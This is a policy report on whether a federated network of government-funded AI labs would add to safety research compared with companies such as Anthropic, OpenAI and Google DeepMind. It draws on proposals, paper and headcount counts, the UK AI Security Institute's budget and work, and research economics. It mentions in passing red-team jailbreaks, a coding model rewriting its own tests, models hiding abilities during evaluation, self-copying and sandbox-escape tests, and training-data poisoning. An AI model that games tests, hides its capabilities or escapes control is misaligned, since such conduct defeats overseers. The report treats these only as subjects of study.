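# Would a Federated Network of Public AI Labs Produce More Safety Research than Private Labs?

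## What a federated network of public AI labs would be

A federated network of public AI labs is a proposed group of laboratories that would take their mission and most of their money from governments, keep their own directors and staff, and share standards, facilities or results under common rules. At present a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do most of the research on frontier models, the AI systems at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. These private labs also decide how much of their effort goes into safety research, which is work meant to measure, prevent or reduce serious harm from AI. Advocates of public labs want part of that decision to be made outside these companies.

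The idea is usually called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, first suggested it publicly at a Geneva summit in 2017. Chatham House, a London policy institute, relays the safety argument that for-profit companies may undersupply things that benefit everybody, such as benchmarks and auditing tools, and that a public body could supply them. But GCSP points out that the name doesn't specify whether such a body would train frontier models, build useful applications, or do fundamental and safety research. That choice can change the yearly budget by a factor of roughly a hundred.

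### Legal forms

A public lab is one that gets its mission and main funding from government, whoever employs its staff. This definition includes the many well-known government laboratories whose staff are not civil servants.

A public AI lab can be run by the government. One example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Another is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre inside the US Department of Commerce, which began as the US AI Safety Institute. A minister can set up such a lab inside an existing department, but the lab must then follow the department's rules on hiring and pay.

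The government owns a contractor-operated lab, and a university, company or non-profit runs it under contract. Most US national laboratories work this way. Many are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a US legal form for long-term research bodies that work for a government sponsor but employ their own staff. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, an FFRDC that the California Institute of Technology manages for NASA, NASA sets strategic goals, and the laboratory proposes missions that serve them or takes on missions that NASA assigns. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a memo by the Federation of American Scientists, says that a department creating a new FFRDC must show that no existing body meets the need and that the department has enough expertise of its own to judge the work. Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up after the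 first announcement.

A grant-funded non-profit stands further from government. It has its own board, and the sponsor's main lever is the next grant.

A treaty organisation answers to several governments at once. CERN is the usual example. Hoos and Irgens, who both sit on the board of a European confederation of AI laboratories, argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that CERN's treaty secures its funding for decades. They also stress that CERN takes only public funds, which protects its decisions from private interests. Because treaties are slow, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) prefer a Joint Undertaking, an EU legal body through which governments and companies can fund research together, in *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, became operational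 ten months after it was proposed. But a lab set up this way would take company money, so it would lose some of the protection from private interests that Hoos and Irgens value.

### What makes a network federated

In a federated network of public AI labs, each lab has its own management, and common rules bind the labs on something that affects daily work, such as which tests they run or which results they must hand over. If one management appoints the director, sets the research programme and can close the lab, the lab is central, even if it has sites in several countries. A forum is looser than a federation because its members meet and compare notes but have no obligations to one another.

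CERN is a central lab by this test. Hoos and Irgens list physical concentration among the six attributes that explain its success, which makes it an awkward symbol for a federation. The international AI summits that began in 2023 are forums. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is harder to classify. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists eleven participants, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU's AI Office. Each keeps its own staff and minister, so the network counts as a federation only to the extent that its members accept common methods or divide work among themselves.

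The clearest proposal for a federated network is computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). It calls for independent non-profit labs in many democracies, funded mostly with public money, whose only mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue" AI systems that pursue harmful goals. A multilateral organisation would coordinate the labs, set safety and governance standards, and perhaps pool computing resources and some of the funding. The rules would forbid the labs from using AI to gain military or economic dominance.

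Bengio gives several reasons for wanting many labs instead of one. If a country in the group became a dictatorship, or a lab lost control of a system, the others would have comparably powerful AI. Spreading the work also keeps that power out of a few hands. These arguments concern safety from concentrated power, and a reader could accept them and still expect the network to produce less research than a single well-equipped lab. Bengio's only argument directly about output is that research goes faster when groups pursue different approaches independently and then build on each other's progress, as academic groups did in the early years of deep learning. That example predates very expensive training runs, and it may apply better to work that needs ideas than to work that needs a very large computer.

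The EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors proposed another European design with the same leaning, a distributed research institute called EDIRAS. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts it with the Centre for Future Generations' centralised plan.

### What counts as safety research

Safety research covers several kinds of work, and a lab can be good at one and absent from the rest.

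- Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. A team might test whether a model gives usable help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.
- Safeguards stop people from getting harmful help out of a model that could give it. One example is training a model to withstand "jailbreaks", prompts that someone has crafted to get round its limits.
- Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what people actually intend. Bengio compares the problem to a contractor who keeps to the letter of an agreement and violates its spirit. A training method that stops a coding model from rewriting the tests it should pass would belong here.
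- Interpretability research works out what happens inside a model. A researcher might check whether the reasoning that a model writes down matches the computation that produced its answer.
- Monitoring watches models in use, for instance with a second model that reads an AI agent's actions and alerts a person when the agent strays from its task.

The distinction between reliability research and safety research matters when discussing budgets. Making a chatbot less likely to invent a restaurant is reliability research, and such work counts as safety research only where the errors could do serious harm. Several proposals use the term "trustworthy" AI, which covers both.

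### Labs that study models and labs that train them

In one version of the proposal, public labs examine models that companies have already built, while in the other they also train their own frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which compares possible global bodies, makes a related distinction. Its "AI Safety Project" would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, while its "Frontier AI Collaborative" would be an international public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI. The paper cites CERN as a precedent for the safety project, though European politicians mostly cite it as a precedent for building models.

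Studying existing models is far cheaper than building new ones. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of creating an industry-scale model from scratch at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas experiments on existing models need millions of dollars of computing a year. Belfield, writing in September 2024, expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions if trends held. But Chatham House notes that a lab without its own frontier models would depend on companies for information about training data and model design, which they have commercial reasons to keep to themselves. More funding for experiments would not remove this dependence. Some researchers might also find a job away from the most capable systems less attractive.

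A lab that trains its own model can inspect and change every stage of training. It also becomes one more competing developer, with a large part of its staff working on capability. If its model trails the leaders by a generation or two, its safety results may not apply to the most dangerous systems. As a middle option, the Federation's lab could build small models from scratch for experiments, and Chatham House thinks that work on the inner mechanisms of models may not need the latest ones.

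European governments have so far favoured training models. The European Commission has picked a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source frontier model that works in all 24 official EU languages, as Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* reported. Several countries have also agreed on a European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture with over €1 billion in initial funding that is planned to start in the second quarter of 2027. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* says the lab is meant to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Both projects use public money, but their announced aim is sovereignty, so Europe could well have a public frontier lab by the summer of 2027 that does little safety research.

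### The main proposals

The Centre for Future Generations has the largest worked-out plan, which would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. In a separate article, the Centre compares the total to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. Petropoulos and colleagues divide the plan's work into two tracks. On the distributed track, programme directors would give grants to universities, institutes and companies across Europe, like ARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. In-house teams at a secure central facility would do sensitive work, such as AI for cybersecurity. Each programme would begin with a three-month trial in which its director defends its plan, and would end after five to seven years. The Centre's earlier outline, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s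 path* (2024), had one hub for staff and one to five separate hubs for computing.

The plan is for a central institution with a distributed arm. The partners keep their own management, but one body, controlled by a board of member governments, holds the money. The plan reserves at least 25% of computing and staff spending for "foundational" research, which includes interpretability and AI designs with mathematical guarantees. If that share applied to the whole budget, it would be €7.5 billion to €8.75 billion over three years. Not all of that would be safety research in the sense above, and the other three quarters could go to large models, applications such as managing power grids, and hardware.

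The Federation of American Scientists' proposed National AI Laboratory would be much smaller. It would be a single FFRDC for the Department of Commerce and would mainly measure and test models that others have built. A pilot with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The memo gives no budget for the full version, but compares it to the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. The memo calls for close ties and staff exchanges with CAISI, which would help oversee the laboratory, but this would link a lab to its sponsor rather than create a federation of labs. The laboratory's mission would also extend beyond safety to supporting export promotion, export controls and technical standards.

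In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, sketches a much more drastic plan, a civilian project in which a growing coalition of countries and companies would merge their frontier AI efforts. The project would first make its chips and data centres secure enough to prevent model theft, then work out how to scale AI safely, and only then push capabilities well beyond the human level. The order of these steps is central to the plan. Today the best safety engineer helps only one company, which may not have the most advanced model, and every company fears that a pause would let a rival overtake it. A merged project with a long lead could wait without that risk. Brundage allows that it might occupy several sites, but it would remain a single project. The sketch has no budget, and Brundage concedes that it lacks a detailed plan to win over companies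 and governments.

Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. An International AI Agency, modeled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would check that nobody trained dangerous models outside the rules, and countries that refused its safeguards would lose access to advanced chips. The Future of Life Institute (2024) published an outline with the same two bodies and all frontier training in one facility. Belfield refers to "facilities", but the plan is still centralized.

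The four plans with the most institutional detail are all either central or central with a distributed arm. Bengio's proposed network is federated, but the proposal doesn't include a budget or a list of sites. Evidence about what a federation would produce therefore has to come mostly from other fields and from existing government institutes.

### Counting the output

The title question has two readings. A network might produce more safety research than the private labs do, or the world might have more of it with the network than without. A small network could easily fail the first test and pass the second, and the second matters more to a government deciding where to put its money. The following formula is this report's own device for keeping track of it:

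Change in useful safety research = N × q × u − D + E

N is the number of researchers the network keeps on safety work, which may be well below the number it hires. q is the number of results per researcher per year, and u is the share of those results that reach people who can use them, such as engineers at a company or officials at a regulator. D is displacement, the private safety research that does not happen because public labs do it or have hired the people who would have done it. E is private work that the network makes possible, for example when a company's team uses a public benchmark that it would not have built itself. D and E are measured in useful results per year, as is the product of N, q and u.

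An example with invented numbers shows why D matters. Suppose a network keeps 400 people on safety work, each produces 1.5 results a year, and half of the results reach someone who can use them. That makes 300 useful results a year. Suppose also that 150 of the 400 came from company safety teams, where each would have produced two results a year, with 60% reaching users. If the companies leave those posts empty, D is 180, and the world gains 120 useful results plus whatever E adds. Leaving E aside, the gain falls to zero with 250 such recruits, and if all 400 came from companies, the world would have fewer useful results than before. D shrinks if companies refill the posts with newcomers to the field, so the gain depends heavily on how many people can do this work.

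The proposals affect different terms. Bengio wants the labs to keep their defensive methods confidential, which would lower u for everyone outside the network. The Federation of American Scientists counts on the freedom to publish to attract researchers, which would raise both N and u. Brundage and Belfield would bring the companies' own teams inside the public project, which would make both D and N very large. The comparison with private labs would then largely become a question of whether the same people would do more safety work in a public project.

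More safety research is not necessarily better, because a hundred small refinements of existing tests may prevent less harm than one method that keeps a powerful model under control.

### Is research the bottleneck?

Some campaigners for binding limits on AI think this whole discussion misses the point, because the shortage is of enforcement and the political will behind it. They argue that companies already know of dangers they lack the incentive to address, and that another laboratory, however good, would not change that incentive. They want governments to agree on red lines first and then build an inspectorate. They also worry that a new research centre, which ministers would be glad to announce, could take the place of a rule that companies would resist. Chatham House warns more mildly that a focus on technical fixes could distract from regulation, accountability and public engagement.

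Bengio gives the best reply, arguing that regulation is bound to be imperfect or late, partly because nobody yet knows the best methods to evaluate and mitigate catastrophic risks. Some countries will have weak rules, and criminals will break the rules even where they are strong. Regulators also can't enforce a red line until someone can measure whether a model has crossed it. Under Belfield's scheme, for example, regulators could refuse to let a company release a model if independent tests did not show it to be acceptably safe, but somebody has to invent those tests. Chatham House likewise sees a research body as a complement to regulation.

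The reply is strong for evaluations and methods of checking compliance, but weaker for other safety research. A better theory of what happens inside a model does not help a regulator who has no power to act on it. Timing also favours the campaigners if they are right that the danger is close, since an FFRDC takes about 18 months to open and a treaty organisation takes longer. Their argument concerns u in the formula. If no law obliges companies to fix what a public lab finds, its findings reach the people who could use them only if those people choose to listen.

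## How much safety research companies and public bodies produce now

Companies employ several times as many safety researchers as any public lab, and their papers are cited far more than university papers. Universities publish the most, but they are not public labs, because their researchers mostly choose their own topics. AISI, probably the largest public lab in the field, has a little over 100 technical staff, and much of their work goes into test reports and confidential findings that no count of papers includes. The baseline for a future network therefore depends a good deal on what one counts.

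### Conference papers

The widest count covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. In a study published in 2026, researchers used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts. These were all the papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026. The model put each paper in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then sorted the safety papers into 17 topics. Papers counted as safety if they dealt with misalignment or risks from frontier models, so those about factual errors or unfair decisions did not.

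The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety research. Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 accepted papers (0.3%) in 2019 to 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, even though the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a similar result in 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some conferences on language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, compared with 0.7% and 6.1% in the three-conference count. The two sets of papers overlap heavily, and in both cases a language model classified the papers using a definition written by researchers. Their agreement is better evidence that safety's share grew than that any particular paper was classified correctly. Neither count measures quality. Silva found that 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, which can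 show that a method scores well on a benchmark but not that it prevents harm in use.

About 2,300 of the papers in the three-conference count were searched for the names of known safety organisations and funders. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. Companies ranked highest when every paper with an affiliated author was counted, with Google DeepMind at 107, OpenAI at 74 and Anthropic at 51. Google DeepMind's staff had evidently helped with about 65 papers led by others.

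The count of lead organisations favours MATS and Mila. MATS gets credit even if its name appears only in the acknowledgments, and Mila is sometimes counted as the leader of work that its members only co-authored or mentored. The researchers did not extend this leniency to companies. Counting any affiliation favours companies instead, since one company co-author among ten academics is enough to add a paper to the company's total.

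Only about 600 of the papers had a confirmed link to any organisation or funder on the list, and for 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The search probably missed a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain why most papers had no confirmed link. Most of the growth has come from people outside the specialist organisations, so neither the leading companies nor the government institutes write most of the safety papers at these conferences.

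Conference papers are also a poor measure of what a government testing lab does. The count includes 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 55 on evaluating dangerous capabilities, 53 on monitoring and 9 on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. Testers often publish their results as reports, which the count leaves out along with preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. The count also wouldn't reflect a dangerous flaw that a government lab found and the company fixed before release.

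### Universities against companies

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from companies and universities. They searched an open research database for papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The database had no Anthropic papers, so they added work from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, some of it taken from the dataset of a 2024 study of research gaps at companies. They then used keywords, followed by a language model, to narrow 9,439 papers to 1,178 on safety and reliability.

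The universities contributed to 795 of these papers and the companies to 383. But many papers have authors from several places, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution a share in proportion to its authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Counted this way, the universities produced 438 papers and the companies 255, which lowers the ratio of university to company papers from about 2.1 to about 1.7. Each author of a paper counts equally, so a student who ran every experiment gets the same credit as a senior colleague who commented on the draft.

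Ranking by citations reverses the order, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI papers, company papers average 78 citations and university papers average 22. Even after Strauss and colleagues allowed for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of a university paper of being among the most cited 1%. The companies' true lead is probably larger, because the data lack the full version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

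Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, which may be partly because it describes a widely used model. They don't show that a developer adopted the method. A confidential warning to a company might lead to a fix within days but would never be cited, so counting citations favours published research over the kind of work that AISI often does.

The "safety and reliability" paper counts include work on bias, privacy and factual errors, much of which is not safety research. The sample also covers most of the leading American developers but only six of hundreds of universities, so adding more universities would widen the academic lead.

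That lead is still weak evidence about public labs. Four of the six universities are private. Governments pay for part of the research at all six, but no government department sets their tasks or could move their staff onto an urgent problem. The 438 papers are better evidence about recruitment, since they show that many people outside the companies already know how to do this work. A new public lab could hire some of these people without taking staff from a company's safety team. Universities would then produce fewer papers, a loss that displacement (D in the formula) leaves out.

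### The safety share of company research

A company that publishes a lot can look productive in safety research even if safety is a small part of its work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to measure that part using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication list, which starts in 2023. A language model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The paper counts an item as safety research if the model's probability for safety was above 50%, and fits a curve over time for each company.

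The share of research devoted to safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell steadily at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic surprised the author, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on what it published around 2023.

The comparison between companies is weak, as the author acknowledges, because Google DeepMind's list includes ordinary papers, while the other two companies choose what to put on their blogs. A fall in Anthropic's share might only mean that its product teams have started to post more. The trend within each company is somewhat more informative, although a title is weak evidence of what a paper contains. Counting posts can also give misleading results. AISI's index has about 40 entries between February and late October 2026, so by this measure a lab of 100 people would look several times as productive as OpenAI, whose 59 posts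 cover ten years.

### Safety staff at the companies

A headcount, unlike a count of papers, includes people whose work stays inside the company. The best-known recent one is by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called it a rough estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026, or about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

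Companies vary widely around the average. Mentat mentions reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Olson did not disclose the counting method, and "safety" can cover jobs as different as studying deception in models, removing abusive accounts and writing policy papers. The total may also have changed since March, when OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its workforce during the year.

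A stricter definition produces much smaller numbers. A 2025 estimate counted only people working full-time on technical safety research, leaving out engineers who work on safety some of the time. It put the totals at 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 620 worldwide. The estimate was based partly on published research agendas and output, and was published with a caveat that the numbers for fast-growing companies could be too low. OpenAI may well have hired more safety staff between the two counts, but the jump from 15 to about 200 is probably due more to different definitions than to hiring.

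This uncertainty matters more for the companies than for AISI. A company can reasonably include or exclude the engineers who build its chatbot's filters when it counts safety staff, while nearly all of AISI's technical staff work on safety under any definition.

### What AISI produces

By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its director (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). The tests cover, among other things, whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it hides its abilities during testing. In joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic that year, AISI found dozens of weaknesses in their safeguards against biological misuse. Some were "universal jailbreaks", which get a model to answer many different harmful requests.

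This work reaches developers more directly than most papers do. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, the group that attacks models to find weaknesses, described the process in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). His team had recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot after about six hours. The team gives its results to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. According to the newspaper, the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so a count of its publications understates its output by an unknown amount. The same is true of companies that keep research internal, so outsiders can't tell which side has more unpublished work.

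The institute's open research is substantial for its size. According to Beaumont, it has published its first paper in *Science*, based on an experiment with more than 76,000 people on how AI systems persuade. The AI Security Institute's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers for that year's conference. In one, the institute and the research group EleutherAI found that removing harmful material from training data can be ten times as effective against later tampering as defences added after training. Another describes RepliBench, which uses 65 tasks to test whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself to other computers.

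Ten is small compared with the 744 safety papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted in 2025, and AISI did not lead all ten. For example, it contributed to a review of 445 benchmarks and ran a public red-teaming contest with the security company Gray Swan, in which 2,000 participants made AI agents break their rules more than 60,000 times. Joint work is hard to credit to either the public or the private side. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint study on corrupting a model's training data, and a count by affiliation would credit each of them with a full paper. Dividing the credit among the individual authors avoids this triple counting. But if the study would not have happened without AISI, even the private share of it is partly a public contribution, the term E in the formula.

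Paper counts also mostly miss software. AISI released Inspect, a program for running tests on language models, in 2024 and has kept adding to it. ControlArena, released in October 2025, provides ready-made experiments on controlling AI agents. AISI's index lists several more releases in 2026, including a test of whether agents can break out of a closed computing environment and a tool that stops an evaluation once the result is precise enough. Beaumont describes the Inspect family as the most widely used government-backed evaluation tools, with users in companies, universities and other governments. The claim is plausible, but Beaumont gives no user numbers. When a company's researchers publish a study that they ran on Inspect, the paper counts toward the company's total.

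AISI also funds research by others. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that it runs with partners. New partners had brought the fund to £27 million, which allows an average of at most £450,000 per grant, or less if the fund is holding some back for later rounds. If each grant paid for two researchers, the fund would support 120 people, about as many as AISI's own technical staff. Their results will appear under the names of the universities or non-profits that employ them, and few can have appeared yet. Some recipients might have found the money elsewhere, so the fund may have added fewer than 60 projects.

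### AISI's budget and staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its budget at £66 million per financial year. The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that the government had backed it with £360 million, but did not give a period. The larger figure is almost certainly a total for several years, since it would last about five and a half years at £66 million a year.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, again without specifying the period it covers, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread evenly over three years, the money would raise the annual budget by £40 million, from £66 million to £106 million. Over five years it would add £24 million a year. The £66 million figure may be slightly out of date, since AISI's website still places the institute in the science department, whereas Computer Weekly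 reported in July 2026 that it would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

The staff figures differ mainly in whom they include. The New York Times reports "roughly 100 employees", but AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, with its policy, operations and strategy teams listed separately. The AI minister also put the number of technical experts at over a hundred (Narayan, 2026, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The newspaper's figure seems to cover only technical staff, so total employment must be higher. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, so its technical team has roughly tripled in about two years.

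AISI's £66 million budget comes to £660,000 for each of its 100 technical staff. Most of its workers earn £145,000 or less, so much of the budget must pay for things besides researchers, such as other staff, computing and grants. The institute also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, whose cost may not appear in its budget.

AISI is also unusual among public labs. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. At the newspaper's exchange rate, AISI's yearly budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, but no published comparison suggests that a typical one resembles AISI. A network of existing institutes would therefore have much less capacity than its number of members implies.

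### How many AISIs would match the companies

To match the 373 safety researchers Olson counted at four companies, a public network would need AISI, which has 100, and three more labs of its size. At AISI's £66 million a year each, the four labs would cost about £264 million a year. The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European lab would cost at least €10 billion a year, mostly for data centres, so matching the companies' safety headcount is one of the cheaper goals a network could choose.

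The answer depends on who counts as safety staff. The second row below changes only OpenAI's figure, from the reported 200 to the stricter estimate of 15. The third doubles Olson's count, as a guess at what it would be if it included people who spend part of their time on safety.

| Company safety staff | Number | Labs of AISI's size |
|---|---|---|
| Olson's count | 373 | 4 |
| OpenAI counted strictly | 188 | 2 |
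| Olson's count doubled | 746 | 8 |

Equal headcount would not mean equal output, because a researcher's situation affects the number of results (q in the formula) and the share that gets used (u). A company's safety researcher can often see how colleagues trained a model and can ask them to change it. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. They also spend part of their time testing new models to a deadline. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Running an established test on a new model helps the government and the developer, but it usually adds less to general knowledge than inventing a test does.

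AISI can test and compare several companies' models, while a company's team works mostly on its own products. A flaw it finds in one company's safeguards may also exist in others', so one discovery can lead to several repairs. AISI's staff also have no product to sell, though this matters only if they are free to report what they find.

The earlier example used invented rates of two results a year for a company researcher, with 60% reaching users, and 1.5 for a public researcher, with half reaching users. At those rates, the companies' 373 people would produce about 448 results a year that reach users, and the network would need 597 people, or six labs of AISI's size, to match them. If public researchers also produced two results a year, and 80% reached users because the labs shared them with every developer, the network would need only 280 people, or three labs. Nobody has measured these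 rates for companies or public labs, so the number of people needed could fall outside this range.

The network could also overtake the companies by hiring their staff, which might not increase the number of safety researchers in the world. Suppose AISI and its new partner labs hired 137 safety researchers from the four companies, and the companies left the posts empty. The public labs would then have 237 safety researchers and the companies 236, but the combined total would still be 473.

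## Which safety research companies pay for and which they leave undone

A public lab can add less safety research than its headcount suggests, either because it hires researchers away from companies or because it does work that a company would have paid for anyway. What a network adds therefore depends on which safety research companies already have reason to fund. Economists worked out much of the theory for research in general around 1960.

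### Why companies underfund knowledge

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons to expect private companies to spend too little on research. First, research is risky, and insurance against failure would weaken the researcher's motive to succeed. Second, the company collects only part of what a discovery is worth, because using knowledge tends to reveal it and employees carry it to their next job. Third, supplying knowledge to one more user costs almost nothing, so its ideal price is close to zero, and at that price nobody earns anything by producing it.

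Discoveries are also hard to sell, because a buyer can't judge a discovery's value before seeing it and has no need to pay afterward. Patents help, but Arrow thought no workable patent law could make users pay for every later use, especially when the user is another inventor. He therefore expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, which is used mainly in further research. A company that sells in many markets is more likely to find a use for a basic discovery. Among French firms between 2000 and 2006, those active in more industries did more basic research relative to applied research, even after allowing for firm size.

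Safety research also benefits people outside the industry. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the economists' term "public good", meaning something that people can enjoy without using it up and that nobody can withhold from others. A lower risk of AI catastrophe fits the definition. The company that lowers the risk pays for the work, but everyone benefits, including rivals that did nothing, so each company is tempted to wait for the others. Knowledge of how to lower the risk is different because its owner can keep it secret.

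### Two projects that cost $10 million

Suppose a safety result costs $10 million to produce and is worth $6 million to the company that makes it and $4 million to each of five rivals. Its total value is $26 million, but a company that funded it alone would lose $4 million, so none does. The rivals could cover that loss by contributing $800,000 each, and each would still gain $3.2 million. But each would do better if the others paid, and companies that coordinate their research may also worry about antitrust law.

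A public lab could spend the $10 million and give the result to all six companies. A government could also pay the first company slightly more than $4 million to do the work and share it, which would produce the same benefit for less than half the public money. The public-goods argument therefore supports public funding more directly than it supports public labs.

Now suppose another result also costs $10 million but is worth $15 million to the company that produces it. The company will do the work without help and gain $5 million. If a public lab does it first, the company saves $10 million, and the world has the same result it would have had anyway. In the formula, displacement (D) cancels the lab's contribution. The lab still contributes if the company would have kept the result secret, because a public version helps its rivals, or if the company spends the money it saved on other safety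 research.

Officials can't easily tell the two projects apart, because only the company knows what a result is worth to it. A company that wants a grant has an incentive to claim that a project worth $15 million to it is worth only $6 million.

Neither example counts the harm that the research would prevent to people outside the industry. If the law made the first company liable for that harm, and the research lowered its expected damages by $5 million, the project would be worth $11 million to the company, which would then fund it. Better liability rules could therefore lead companies to fund research that a public lab was set up to do.

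Governments face the free-rider problem too. Each member of a federated network benefits from the others' published research regardless of what it spends, and Britain already spends far more on its institute than the United States spends on its own. Blomquist and colleagues note that a state with enough at stake may supply a public good alone, which could explain why one government pays for a large lab without waiting for a network.

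### Work that is hard to measure

The two examples treat a company as a single decision-maker, but its staff's work also depends on what managers reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employees who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect the teacher to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

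In a simple version of their model, an employee earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for each measured result. If an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another, the employee spends the next hour wherever it earns more. A task that nobody can measure earns no bonus, so a bonus on the measured task draws time away from the unmeasured one. The best contract may then be a flat wage, even if one task is easy to measure. The employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone on a fixed salary.

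An AI company can measure revenue, release dates and benchmark scores within weeks, but it can't easily measure a small reduction in the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Giving safety research to a separate team can keep it from being neglected in favor of work that is easier to measure, but only as long as managers don't judge the team by what it does for the product.

Public labs don't need to earn product revenue, but they have the same measurement problem as private labs. AISI can report how many models it has tested, and a minister can repeat the number, but neither has anything to announce when a researcher spends two years on a method that fails.

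### When research should leave the company

If a $4 million grant can get a company to do the work, advocates of public labs need another reason to move the research elsewhere. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) offers one based on who decides what scientists work on. In its model, an idea earns money only if it succeeds at every one of several stages. Scientists like to choose their own approach. A university lets them, but they may choose one with no practical value, while a company can order them to take the practical approach but has to pay them extra for giving up the choice. The evidence for this premium includes a study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found that jobs offering research freedom or encouraging publication paid substantially less.

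For a stage with one scientist, let p be the chance that practical work succeeds and V the value of success. Let z be the extra pay a scientist wants for doing the less attractive work, and a the chance that he would have chosen the practical approach anyway. The university's expected gain is apV minus the normal wage. The company's is pV minus the normal wage and minus (1 − a)z, the average premium. The company does better when:

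pV > z

If z is $200,000 and p is 10% (both invented figures), the company is the better place for the work when V, the value of success, is more than $2 million. V is small in the early stages because later stages may fail. In Aghion and colleagues' example, a drug needs ten successful stages and would be worth $10 billion. If the last nine stages have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success in the first is worth only about $10 million. A company may also ignore a promising but distant branch of research because a less valuable project is closer to market.

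In this model, universities have a greater advantage than public labs in general. Scientists accept lower pay in exchange for freedom, and a government testing lab that assigns its staff to each new AI model gives them little of it. A public lab would get the advantage only if its sponsor let its researchers choose many of their own projects.

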